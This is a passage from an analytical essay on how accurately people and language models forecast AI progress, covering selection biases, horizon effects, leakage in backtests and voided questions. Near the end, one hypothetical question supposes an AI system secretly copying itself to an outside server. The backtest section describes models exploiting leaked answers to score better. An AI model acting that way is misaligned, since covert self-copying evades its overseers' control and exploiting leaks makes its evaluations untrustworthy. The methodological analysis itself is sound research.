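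Resolved questions remain skewed toward short horizons, even on an old platform, as long as the rate of question writing keeps growing. If that rate doubles every $d$ years, the share of $T$-year questions that have come due approaches $2^{-T/d}$ as the platform ages. With a doubling every two years, the limit is 71% for one-year questions, 35% for three-year questions and 3% for ten-year questions.

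Real records show the same pattern. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav analysed about 48,000 data points from Metaculus, which launched in 2015, and 44,000 forecasts from PredictionBook, a less formal site launched in 2008. The longest forecast horizon was just under four years on Metaculus and just over ten on PredictionBook. On both sites the median was about four months, and three quarters of the forecasts had horizons of less than a year. AI questions may have even shorter horizons, since the resolved binary ones in a 2021 study by Charles Dillon had a median term of 77 days.

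Incentives also favour questions that resolve soon. A trader who buys shares in a question about 2040 may have money tied up until then. In the tournament described in Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, people forecast the same quantities, including the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system, for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Metaculus offered $8,000 for accuracy on the 2023 questions and another $8,000 for 2025. For the three later dates it offered $4,000 for good comments and nothing for accuracy.

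### Scores at different distances

An obvious way to measure the effect of distance is to score the crowd's forecasts at several points before resolution. Grilo did this in 2023 for the questions with Metaculus's "Artificial intelligence" label:

| Time before resolution | Questions | Community prediction (Brier) | Metaculus prediction (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
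| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |

The community prediction seems to become no more accurate than a constant 50% forecast within a year. The Metaculus prediction seems to be more accurate further from resolution. It would be very strange if this were true of any given question, because forecasters learn more as the resolution date approaches.

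Each row covers a different set of questions, so the two columns don't show how forecasts change over time. Only 13 of the 46 questions had a forecast a year before they resolved, and only those appear in the one-year row. Suppose the Metaculus prediction scored 0.05 at resolution on those 13. The other 33 must then have averaged about 0.159 to give the overall 0.128. Forecasts on the 13 would then have been about twice as bad a year out (0.107) as at resolution, as one would expect, and the table would look the same.

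The community column doesn't measure decay either. The 13 long questions may also have scored 0.254 at resolution, with the other 33 averaging 0.176, in which case the crowd's forecasts on the long questions did not improve during their final year. An analyst would have to score the same 13 questions at every distance to find out whether they did.

Grilo pointed out that, across the whole site, questions with longer lifetimes resolved Yes less often (a correlation of −0.129), which makes a low Brier score easier to get on them.

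He also concluded that community predictions on AI made six months or more before resolution were about as bad as a constant 50% forecast, or worse. This is true of the questions he looked at, but there were very few of them. By the rough method used above for the 64 AI questions, the standard error on 13 questions is about 0.05, so a score of 0.254 is compatible with moderate skill. The three-year row is based on a single question, where the community prediction was 54 percentage points from the outcome.

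Over all Metaculus questions, where the samples are larger, the community prediction scored 0.092 at resolution (1,710 questions), 0.145 one year before (334 questions), 0.133 three years before (57 questions) and 0.278 five years before (8 questions). Changes in the mix of questions could account for much of this uneven pattern.

### Comparing forecasts on the same question

niplav makes three comparisons to separate the effect of distance from the effect of the mix of questions. The first pools all forecasts and tests whether those with longer horizons score worse. The second averages the forecasts on each question and tests whether questions with longer lives score worse. The third tests whether the early forecasts within each question were worse than the late ones.

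These comparisons can disagree. Take one short, hard question that resolves Yes and one long, easy question that resolves No:

| Question | Forecast horizon | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, hard | 1 day | 60% | 0.16 |
| Short, hard | 1 month | 50% | 0.25 |
| Long, easy | 2 years | 20% | 0.04 |
| Long, easy | 3 years | 30% | 0.09 |

The earlier forecast is worse on each question. But forecasts made years ahead have an average score of 0.065, and those made at most a month ahead average 0.205 (lower is better), so an analyst who pooled all four would conclude that forecasts are more accurate when made further ahead. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

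In the pooled PredictionBook data, the correlation between horizon and Brier score was −0.02, meaning that longer-range forecasts were very slightly better. The correlation between questions was −0.05, but within questions, earlier forecasts were worse. On Metaculus, the pooled correlation was +0.02, the correlation between questions was −0.01 (indistinguishable from zero), and earlier forecasts on the same question were again worse. niplav suspects that people ask long-range questions about relatively predictable things, such as population and climate, and short-range questions about elections and markets.

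The within-question result is believable in direction but not in size. The average fitted line for Metaculus adds 0.003 to the Brier score for each day further from resolution, so it would pass 1, the worst possible score, in under a year. Many questions are open for only a few weeks while the news changes quickly, and a straight line fitted to those weeks can't sensibly be extended to a year.

niplav also tried to estimate the distance at which forecasts become no better than chance. For the pooled Metaculus forecasts, one plausible curve gave 3.6 years and another gave 75 days. For PredictionBook the same two curves gave 18 years and less than a day. The data evidently can't locate this limit, which is unfortunate for anyone who wants to know whether 2035 is beyond it.

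Dillon ran a general study of horizons too, in 2021, mostly on PredictionBook. He also worked out the score that each group of forecasts would have received if it had been perfectly calibrated:

| Forecast horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
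| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Scores improve by 0.022 from the top row to the bottom, and expected scores improve by 0.020. Almost all of the apparent improvement therefore comes from people giving more extreme probabilities, mostly low ones, on long-range questions.

Dillon found that events happened less often than forecasters predicted, and that the gap widened at longer horizons. The Metaculus community prediction was well calibrated at horizons under a year but showed the same tendency at longer ones.

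A Brier score can hide this error. Suppose a crowd gives 30% to events that really have a 20% chance. Its expected score is 0.17, which is better than the 0.21 it would expect if 30% of the events happened, even though its forecasts are 1.5 times the true probability. The score is better because the forecasts favor No, and No is more common than the crowd predicted.

Dillon fitted a correction for each range of horizons. The corrections lower a 60% forecast to about 55% for horizons under a year, 44% for one to three years and 41% for more than five. He advised caution about these figures, and applying them to AI would be risky because the crowd's largest known errors there are on events it thought unlikely but that then happened, as the multi-year forecasts below show.

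### Older forecasts

Forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s seem to do little to make up for the platforms' short history. Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence from them in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, which defines "long-range" as ten years or more, and found very little he could learn from.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It's unclear whether a program that did well only on IQ tests would count. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the researchers who tried to score it had two sources with substantially different figures, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

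A study commissioned by Open Philanthropy treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that certain deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study scored this as wrong by 13 years because the stations had already had those antennas in 1972. Anyone who read only the study's error figures would count the forecast as a failure of foresight.

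Most of the old forecasts also came without probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was overconfident. Studies seldom included a simple baseline, such as an extrapolated trend, and often nobody planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser also complained that few studies could show why one method did better than another, and that past exercises may not resemble the forecasts a grantmaker needs today.

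The best evidence he found was from Tetlock, whose long-running study of political and economic experts included questions with horizons of up to 25 years. When Tetlock published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due and none of the 25-year ones had. His "long-term" results are therefore mostly about three to five years:

| Experts' forecasts | Calibration score (lower is better) | Discrimination score (higher is better) |
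|---|---|---|
| Short-term (1–2 years) | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Long-term (mostly 3–5 years) | 0.026 | 0.021 |

The calibration scores mean that the experts' probabilities were off by roughly 15 percentage points at short range and 16 at long range. The discrimination scores mean that the forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at short range and 13% at long range. Muehlhauser found this decline smaller than he had expected from Tetlock's description of accuracy falling towards chance by five years out.

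### From months to decades

A crowd's good record on several hundred questions lasting a few months each is some reason to trust its forecast for 2035, if the habits that make for good short-term forecasts, such as starting from base rates and avoiding overconfidence, also help over ten years. Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, offers some support. Open Philanthropy reproduced figures from it on how often forecasters were on the right side of 50%. According to these figures, ordinary forecasters were at chance about 375 days before a question closed, while superforecasters were well above chance and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Presumably the 375-day figure comes from a smaller set of longer questions, so it has the same weakness as Grilo's table.

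In Open Philanthropy's AI tournament, Prieto likewise found no effect of horizon on accuracy.

Some distant outcomes are also easier to predict than near ones. niplav gives the example of a double pendulum, whose position one second from now is harder to predict than its position an hour from now, when it will be hanging still. The same may be true of a benchmark with a maximum score. In 2021 it was hard to predict when AI would master a particular mathematics test, but much easier to predict that it would do so by 2050.

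The main argument against inferring long-range accuracy from short-range accuracy is that small disagreements compound. Suppose two forecasters agree on the computation used in today's largest AI training run, but one expects the yearly growth factor to be 1.3 times what the other expects. After a year, their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.3, which could easily fall within the uncertainty of the estimates. The difference grows to a factor of 14 after ten years and about 700 after 25. The two might score equally on one-year questions even though at most one of them has a useful forecast for 2050.

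Long-range errors are also more likely to have a common cause. Dillon expected that the pandemic had upset many unrelated forecasts made in 2015. If AI research automates itself quickly, or stalls for lack of money, thousands of forecasts for 2035 will be wrong in the same direction. A hundred separate short-range questions don't test a crowd's judgement on a single uncertainty that large.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, forecasters cannot be calibrated directly on the arrival of general AI, and the practical substitute is to track their accuracy on intermediate questions that resolve. The review treats extending short-range methods to long horizons as an open problem. The substitute works only if people who do well on the intermediate questions also make better long-range forecasts, and there is now some evidence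 on intermediate questions that stayed open for years.

### Multi-year AI forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. With 22% of the questions scored, the formula for the worst-case bias gives 1.9 standard deviations of the loss, so the average loss on the resolved questions could be very different from the average on the full set.

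Both groups underestimated AI progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
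| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the experts gave the actual results of the four AI tests a probability of 24.6%, while the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Yet across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Someone interested only in AI would therefore miss an important difference by looking at the overall track record. Four tests are a small sample, though, and the two on mathematics are not independent.

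The institute also used the tournament to check whether people with better short-run accuracy had different views about long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, so short-run accuracy is no reason to prefer either the pessimists or the optimists about AI risk by 2100.

This was a weak test, however. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen and quantities that changed slowly. Such questions do little to identify who understands a possible break in the trend. The participants' median forecast did better than individuals by about one standard deviation, but it didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation.

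An earlier contest shows how forecasts for a single benchmark changed with the time horizon. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, with larger payouts for later dates. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022 and a little over 50% in 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 figure was so high.

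*AI forecasting one year in* reported that the actual MATH score in June 2022 was 50.3%. Progress on MMLU and a video benchmark also beat the forecasts, but progress on resistance to manipulated images was slower than expected. The MATH result came out on the day the question resolved, so a deadline two days earlier would have made the same forecasters look far better.

The four-year MATH forecast was also too low. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* resolved at 69.6% for 2023, and since a best score can't fall, the 2025 figure had to be at least about 19 points above the forecast. But the crowd's median for 2023 on that later question was too high, at 76.3%, and the result fell just below the middle half of its distribution. Applying a rule learned from 2022, such as "forecasters always underestimate benchmarks", would have made the next forecast worse.

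According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, machine-learning researchers had overtaken superforecasters in calibration by the second year of Steinhardt's forecasting experiment, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. If a year can change which group looks more reliable, a ranking from the mid-2020s may not help much in choosing whose forecast for 2050 to believe.

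The next group of questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament resolves in 2030, which will show whether forecasters who were accurate after three years are still accurate after eight. In 2032, researchers will be able to compare one-year, three-year and ten-year forecasts of the same quantities from the Our World in Data tournament, which removes much of the difference in difficulty between questions. If the ten-year forecasts are inaccurate, it may be hard to tell whether ten years was too far ahead to predict or people put less effort into forecasts that carried no prize for accuracy.

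## Why unusually early events are counted first

The question "Will an AI company report $1 trillion in annual revenue before 2035?" can resolve Yes on the day a company publishes the figure, but it can't resolve No until 2035, because a company might still reach $1 trillion before then. Most questions of the form "Will X happen by date T?" work this way, so the ones that resolve before T all resolve Yes. One Metaculus question, about a language model with 100 trillion parameters, resolved Yes almost four years early.

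At any given moment, an analyst can score the events that came quickly but not those still taking longer. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, calls the resulting distortion the surprisingly-early bias. It is a form of survivorship bias, as when engineers study damage only on the aircraft that return. An event can count as surprisingly early even if nearly everyone expected it, as long as it could have come later.

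### A calibrated crowd after two years

Suppose 100 ten-year questions open on the same day, and each has a true probability of 30%. Suppose also that each event has a constant hazard, meaning that if it hasn't happened yet, it is as likely to happen this month as in any other. With a hazard of $\lambda$ per year, the probability that the event has happened by year $t$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. For this to reach 30% after ten years, $\lambda$ must be $-\ln(0.7)/10$, or about 0.036, which gives

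$$P(\text{happened by year } t) = 1 - 0.7^{\,t/10}$$

After two years this probability is 6.9%, so about 7 of the 100 questions have resolved, all of them Yes. A crowd that said 30% on every question was exactly right, but its Brier score on those 7 is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get. The crowd's expected score on all 100 questions is 0.21.

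| Years since opening | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Calibrated crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 16 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 25 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 30 | 70 | 0.21 |

Collecting more resolved questions before the deadline doesn't correct the score. Between the second year and the eighth, the sample more than triples but the score stays at 0.49, so the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The assumption of a constant hazard affects how many questions resolve Yes early, but not the score on each one. If benchmark performance has to improve for years before it can reach a question's threshold, fewer questions will resolve in the first two years, but a 30% forecast will still score 0.49 on each of them.

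A worse crowd can look better on the same questions. A crowd that said 60% would score 0.16 on the early Yeses and 0.30 on the full set. Even a calibrated crowd can gain from the bias, because any forecast above 50% scores better on a Yes than on a No. On events with a true probability of 80%, a calibrated crowd would score 0.04 on the early Yeses and 0.16 overall. The bias can therefore push an average Brier score in either direction, but it more consistently affects calibration, making Yeses seem more common than the crowd predicted.

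The size of the effect depends on how long the questions run compared with the age of the platform. Suppose a twelve-year-old platform has added questions at a steady rate, all with a constant hazard and a 30% true probability of resolving Yes. If they all run for ten years, 61% of the questions resolved so far are Yeses, and a calibrated crowd gets a Brier score of 0.33. If they all run for one year, 31% are Yeses and the crowd scores 0.214, close to the 0.21 it would get without the selection effect.

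Some questions have the opposite asymmetry. "Will the same company's model lead this benchmark throughout 2027?" can resolve No as soon as a rival takes the lead, but Yes only when the year ends. All the early resolutions are therefore No, and the crowd seems to have overestimated the chance of Yes.

### Questions that ask when

On a date question, forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates. If the event doesn't happen within the range, the question can resolve as later than the last date, as long as the question's author left the upper end open. Metaculus explains that "When will a SpaceX Super Heavy Booster fly?" resolved this way because no booster had flown by 29 March 2022. Until the range ends, however, a question can resolve only if the event has already happened.

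Suppose a crowd knows the true distribution for each of 100 date questions, all about events with a constant hazard and a median waiting time of ten years. After two years, about 13 of the events have happened, on average about one year after the questions opened. For these resolved questions, the crowd's median was about nine years too late on average. All 13 events also came before the crowd's 25th percentile, which is a little over four years out. An analyst who saw only these 13 would conclude that the crowd badly underestimated the pace of events.

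The result doesn't require a constant hazard. If the crowd gives the right probability $F(t)$ that an event will happen by time $t$, the events that have happened by then are spread evenly between percentiles 0 and $100F(t)$ of the crowd's distribution. In the example, they fall between percentiles 0 and 13. Prieto's percentile test, which he used mostly on quantities measured at fixed dates, would therefore give misleading results on date questions that are still running.

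A fairer test also includes the open questions. The analyst adds up the probability the crowd gave each event of happening by today and compares the total with the number of events that have happened. In the example, the crowd expected 13 events by the end of the second year, and 13 happened.

### The bias in Metaculus's data

Lehmann first demonstrated the bias with a simulation. He generated 100,000 independent events, gave each a normally distributed date with random parameters, and set a random deadline for each. A perfect forecaster, who knew every distribution, stated the exact probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann then checked the forecaster's calibration at ten successive points. At the first nine, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted. The forecaster looked calibrated only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

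Lehmann used the 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved on Metaculus by August 2024, which had drawn 435,259 forecasts from 12,795 people. Only 35 of the questions had been scheduled to resolve after that month. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, and another whether the United States would list the gray wolf as threatened or endangered again before 2030. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of Yes for a given forecast by a statistically significant 1.47 percentage points.

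That is a small shift, but the 35 questions were only 1.7% of the sample. Most Metaculus questions run for a short time, and the effect could be much larger in a collection of AI questions with deadlines in the 2030s.

Lehmann's remedy is to keep only questions whose scheduled resolution date had passed when the analyst collected the data. Whether a question is in the sample then no longer depends on its outcome. The analyst has to discard questions that have already resolved Yes but whose scheduled date is still to come, which can remove a lot of data. According to Lehmann, Metaculus already adjusts its public track record for the bias. An outside analyst who downloads the questions has to make that adjustment separately.

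Sometimes no question passes the filter. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California. They gave less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 in the area where the Ridgecrest earthquakes, with magnitudes up to 7.1, struck in 2019. The forecasts can't be scored as a set until 2038, so it would be premature to count Ridgecrest against them. Lehmann suggests that an analyst who can't wait could assume a constant yearly risk. A 10% chance over 30 years then becomes a 3.8% chance over the first 11, which the analyst can compare with events up to 2019. This assumption is reasonable for earthquakes but much less so for AI, where an achievement may be almost impossible one year and likely two years later.

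Lehmann prefers forecasts that give a probability for each year, because an analyst can score them up to the present without such assumptions. Date questions on Metaculus already provide these probabilities.

### Dillon's AI questions

Dillon faced this problem in 2021, when he studied 259 AI questions on Metaculus. He used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's open period, so each question counted once and the forecast came before the answer was obvious.

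Of the 41 date questions, 7 had resolved. Six of the seven events came earlier than the crowd had predicted, and five of those came before the crowd's 25th percentile. On its face this is strong evidence that AI was progressing faster than forecasters expected. Dillon suspected a selection effect, because most of the 41 questions had long horizons and only unusually early events could have resolved them yet. He therefore looked up how likely the crowd had thought it that each of the 41 would have resolved by then:

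| Crowd's probability of resolution by then | Questions | Expected resolutions | Actual resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75–5 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1–1.5 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1–2 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 0–7.5 | 3 |

The third column is calculated from the limits of each probability range. The crowd gave 11 questions at least a 25% chance of resolving. It expected between 5.75 and 8.5 of them to resolve, and 4 did. This suggests the crowd expected AI to progress faster than it did.

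The evidence is weak, however. One question in the top row perhaps should have resolved, according to its comments, which would raise the 4 to 5. The bottom row adds little because Dillon had only the crowd's quartiles and couldn't tell a 1% chance from a 20% chance. The crowd expected between 5.75 and 16 of all 41 questions to resolve, and 7 did, which is within that range but near the bottom.

The results for yes-or-no questions were similar. Dillon found 41 resolved questions about whether some development would occur by a certain date. The crowd's median forecasts implied 17.48 Yeses, but there were 11. If the questions were independent and the forecasts were right, 11 or fewer Yeses would occur only 2.5% of the time. The questions weren't independent, so the real probability is higher. The 25th percentile of users' forecasts implied 13.65 Yeses, which made a result of 11 or fewer unremarkable,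 with a probability of 25%.

The crowd's Brier score on these questions did not reveal a problem, since it was 0.2027 and a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same forecasts would have expected 0.2032. But a crowd can forecast too high on every question and still get the score it expects. Forecasts of 30% for events with a 20% chance score 0.04 better than expected, as in the earlier example, but an equal number of 70% forecasts for events with a 60% chance cancels this out, because those score 0.04 worse.

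The selection effect applies in principle to the yes-or-no questions, though Dillon didn't think so, because a question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve Yes early. Removing the early Yeses could only lower the count of 11 and make the crowd look more overoptimistic about AI progress. The correction would probably be small, since these questions all had horizons under a year.

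Unresolved questions are a bigger worry. One author of many AI questions told Dillon he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but 18 months later he hadn't.

The crowd made a different error on the 16 resolved numeric questions. Eight resolved toward faster or less safe progress than forecast and eight resolved the other way, so there was no bias about speed. But only 2 results fell in the middle 50% of the crowd's distribution, where about 8 should have been. If the questions were independent, a crowd with well-calibrated ranges would do that badly about 0.2% of the time. Both of the questions that landed in the middle 50% asked how many papers researchers would publish on a topic, which people can predict fairly well by extending a trend.

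Dillon attributes some of the misses to factors largely unrelated to AI's abilities. A benchmark score might stay the same because nobody had tried to improve it, and a jump in graphics card prices, which he put down to bitcoin mining, pushed one result far outside expectations.

An assessment of the crowd's AI timelines should include the questions that are still open. Including them tentatively suggests that the timelines were, if anything, too short. Counting only the resolved date questions makes the timelines look too long, because in six of those seven questions the event happened earlier than the crowd predicted.

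Dillon's result doesn't show that forecasters in later years expected too much. Steinhardt's forecasters predicted scores on the MATH benchmark for fixed dates, and their forecasts were far too low. Because the dates were fixed, the bias toward counting unusually early events first can't explain their error.

### Why forecasts may be too high to begin with

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026), a larger study, also found that Metaculus users overestimate the chance of events that can happen at any time. Hoga and Lehmann first removed 35 questions to eliminate the surprisingly-early bias, then sorted the remaining yes-or-no questions by hand. The outcomes of 775 questions became known at a scheduled time, as with an election, while 798 questions concerned events that could happen early but couldn't be ruled out early.

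Hoga and Lehmann examined the forecasts of 202 active users. When these users said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on scheduled questions but only 17.1% of the time on questions that could resolve Yes early. The difference remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's two sets of forecasts and balanced them by topic. They estimate that when an event has a true chance of 30%, forecasters give it 32.9% on average if it is scheduled and 36.4% if it can come early.

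The two distortions work in opposite directions. Early Yeses make events look more frequent than they are, so leaving them in a sample can hide that the crowd's forecasts are too high.

Hoga and Lehmann think the cause is impatience. Metaculus scores a forecast as soon as the event happens, so a high forecast may earn its reward soon, while a low one has to wait for the deadline. Suppose an event has a total probability $p$ and a probability $q$ of happening early, and the forecaster values an early reward $1 + r$ times as much as a late one. The forecast with the best expected Brier score, after this discounting, is

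$$G = \frac{p + qr}{1 + qr}$$

With $p$ at 30%, $q$ at 20% and $r$ at 0.5, the best forecast is 36%. If the forecaster is perfectly patient, or the event can't come early, the formula gives $G = p$.

The size of the effect casts some doubt on this explanation. The estimated gap between the two kinds of question is 3.5 points. To raise an honest 30% forecast by that much, a forecaster with the same $q$ would have to value the early reward about 26% more. That is a lot of impatience when half the forecasts were less than four months ahead.

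Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that they can't fully separate impatience from an ordinary bias in judgement. They cite another 197 questions as evidence for impatience, all about events that could be ruled out early but not confirmed early. Forecasts on these questions tended to be too low, as the theory predicts, but the pattern was less clear, and most of the questions were about competitions such as the Super Bowl.

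The bias was about as large when Hoga and Lehmann kept only each person's first forecast on each question. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that people forget to lower their forecasts as a deadline approaches and nothing happens. It's uncertain how well the result applies to AI questions, which accounted for only 2% to 3% of the forecasts.

Hoga and Lehmann also warn against sorting forecasts by how long the event actually took. Suppose all 100 of the ten-year questions above have come due, so that no outcome is missing, and an analyst sorts the opening forecasts by time to resolution. All 16 questions that resolved within five years are Yeses, but only 14 of the other 84, or one in six, are. The crowd forecast 30% every time, and 30% of the questions resolved Yes, yet its forecasts appear far too low at short horizons and far too high at long ones.

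This could explain part of the pattern in Dillon's other 2021 study, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, where the crowd's overestimates grew at longer horizons. It would do so only to the extent that he measured each horizon to the question's actual resolution rather than to its deadline.

### Why Metaculus limits retroactive closure

If an event happens before a question's closing date, Metaculus closes the question at that point, and forecasters get points only for the time up to the event. Many would prefer retroactive closure, in which Metaculus moves the closing date back to before the event and awards full points.

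Metaculus allows a question to close retroactively when the outcome doesn't depend on the timing. A question about whether a rocket launch will succeed can close just before the launch, because the chance of success is much the same on any day. Metaculus doesn't allow this for questions about whether an event will happen by a deadline. An older draft of the policy, since marked obsolete, explains that if such events occur at a roughly constant rate, the probability of Yes falls as time passes without one. For the ten-year questions above, the right forecast falls from 30% at the start to 16% after five uneventful years and 7% after eight.

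Retroactive closure would make the scoring improper on these questions. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and can only happen exactly halfway through the question's term. If it does happen and the question closes retroactively, the forecasts from the first half earn all the points. If it doesn't, the question runs its full term, and the forecasts from the first half earn only half the points. A Yes therefore counts twice as much as a No for anyone forecasting in the first half, and the best forecast is

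$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 46\%$$

The incentive to exaggerate is the same as when half of all Noes go unscored. When Metaculus instead stops awarding points when the event happens, forecasts from the first half earn half the points whatever happens, and the best forecast is the honest 30%, though an impatient forecaster would still exaggerate. Some question authors specify retroactive closure where it isn't appropriate, and Metaculus ignores those instructions when it resolves their questions.

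Analysts can make the same mistake by averaging each question's score over the days it was open and then counting every question equally. In this example, first-half forecasts again get twice as much weight on questions that resolved Yes as on questions that resolved No. Analysts can remove this problem by counting every open day equally or by scoring all questions at a fixed time after they opened, but not by filtering by scheduled date.

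### Backtests of language models

Developers often test how well a language model forecasts by running a backtest, so that they don't have to wait for new questions to resolve. They restrict the model to information from before some past date and ask it about events since then. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the choice of questions can reveal the answers, a problem they call logical leakage.

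Testing a forecaster on a question whose answer is already known can leak the answer. If a time traveller from 2035 who knows the answer asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because nobody could be sure of a no until 2040. Leakage can also reveal a no. In 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. But if a model knows it is being tested on this question in 2025, it can work out that she didn't, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

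Paleka and colleagues found such questions in published datasets. At least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That dataset used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. In another dataset, with questions resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%.

Even a few leaked questions can distort a comparison between a model and people. If an honest human crowd gave 30% to each event that came early, it would score 0.49 on those questions, while a model that deduced the answers would score 0. If the two are equally good on everything else, the model's average is better by 0.019 when 3.8% of the questions leak and by 0.049 when 10% do. An advantage of 0.049 is larger than the gap between Metaculus's crowd and a constant 50% forecast on AI questions in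 the 2023 review.

A model can exploit the leak only if it has access to the test date or has learned it from similar data. Paleka and colleagues don't claim to have shown that any published result depends on this.

Leakage can be worse when developers use a language model to write questions from news articles after the events. Articles mostly cover things that happened, so the questions tend to resolve Yes. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, and the detail reveals the answer.

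Paleka and colleagues tested how much such clues help a model predict answers. They trained a small language model from 2021 on one of these datasets and gave it no news. On four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%, it reached up to 80% accuracy. It got 55% on yes-or-no questions that people had written for Metaculus, where guessing gets 50%.

For questions taken from forecasting platforms, Paleka and colleagues recommend a rule much like Lehmann's. A backtest should include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, which would exclude the Sudan question until 2036.

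## What happens when a question is annulled, ambiguous or never resolved

Some questions pass their scheduled resolution date without getting a score. The platform may void a question, which ends it without an outcome, or nobody may resolve it. An analyst who waits for every deadline to pass avoids the surprisingly-early bias but still has no scores for these questions.

### Why Metaculus voids questions

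Metaculus called all void questions ambiguous until April 2023, when it introduced annulment for questions that are void even though the facts are clear. An analyst has to read each older question to tell the two kinds apart.

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers can understand the criteria differently, resolving the question Yes or No will give one of them a bad score for a sensible reading. The crowd's forecast is also hard to interpret, since it averages answers to two different questions.

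Metaculus gives four common reasons for voiding a question. The first is that there is no clear consensus about what happened. Two organisations might test the same model on the hypothetical mathematics benchmark and report scores of 91% and 88%, with no way to tell which made a mistake. A question with a 90% threshold would then be ambiguous. A question can also become ambiguous if its data source disappears, although administrators try to find an equivalent unless the question forbids it.

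A question can also be underspecified. Suppose the model scores 92% when it can run its own code and 85% when it can't, and the criteria don't mention code. Everyone agrees on the facts and the problem is in the criteria, so Metaculus would annul the question. To prevent this, a question writer would have to anticipate every possible outcome, which gets harder the further away the resolution date is. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, makes the same point about media outlets that close before a question comes due. Long-range questions, which already enter a track record late, are therefore also more likely to be void when they come due.

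Some questions fail because they rest on an assumption that turns out to be false, such as that a company will keep publishing a figure or that a source won't change its methods. The AI Digest survey lost its question about persuasion this way when OpenAI dropped that category from its risk framework. A Metaculus question asked whether Facebook would add a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026, but the question's writer didn't know that Facebook had already added one.

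Metaculus calls the remaining problem "imbalanced outcomes". A hypothetical example is a question on whether an AI system will secretly copy itself to an outside server before 2028. A leaked log could prove that this had happened, but no evidence could rule it out. If Metaculus resolved the question as Yes when such a log appeared and annulled it otherwise, forecasters could predict 99.9% with no risk of a bad score. Metaculus treats this imbalance as a reason to annul a question, presumably even if evidence for Yes turns up. It accepts milder cases, such as a demanding standard of proof that makes No more likely, as long as the question can realistically resolve either way.

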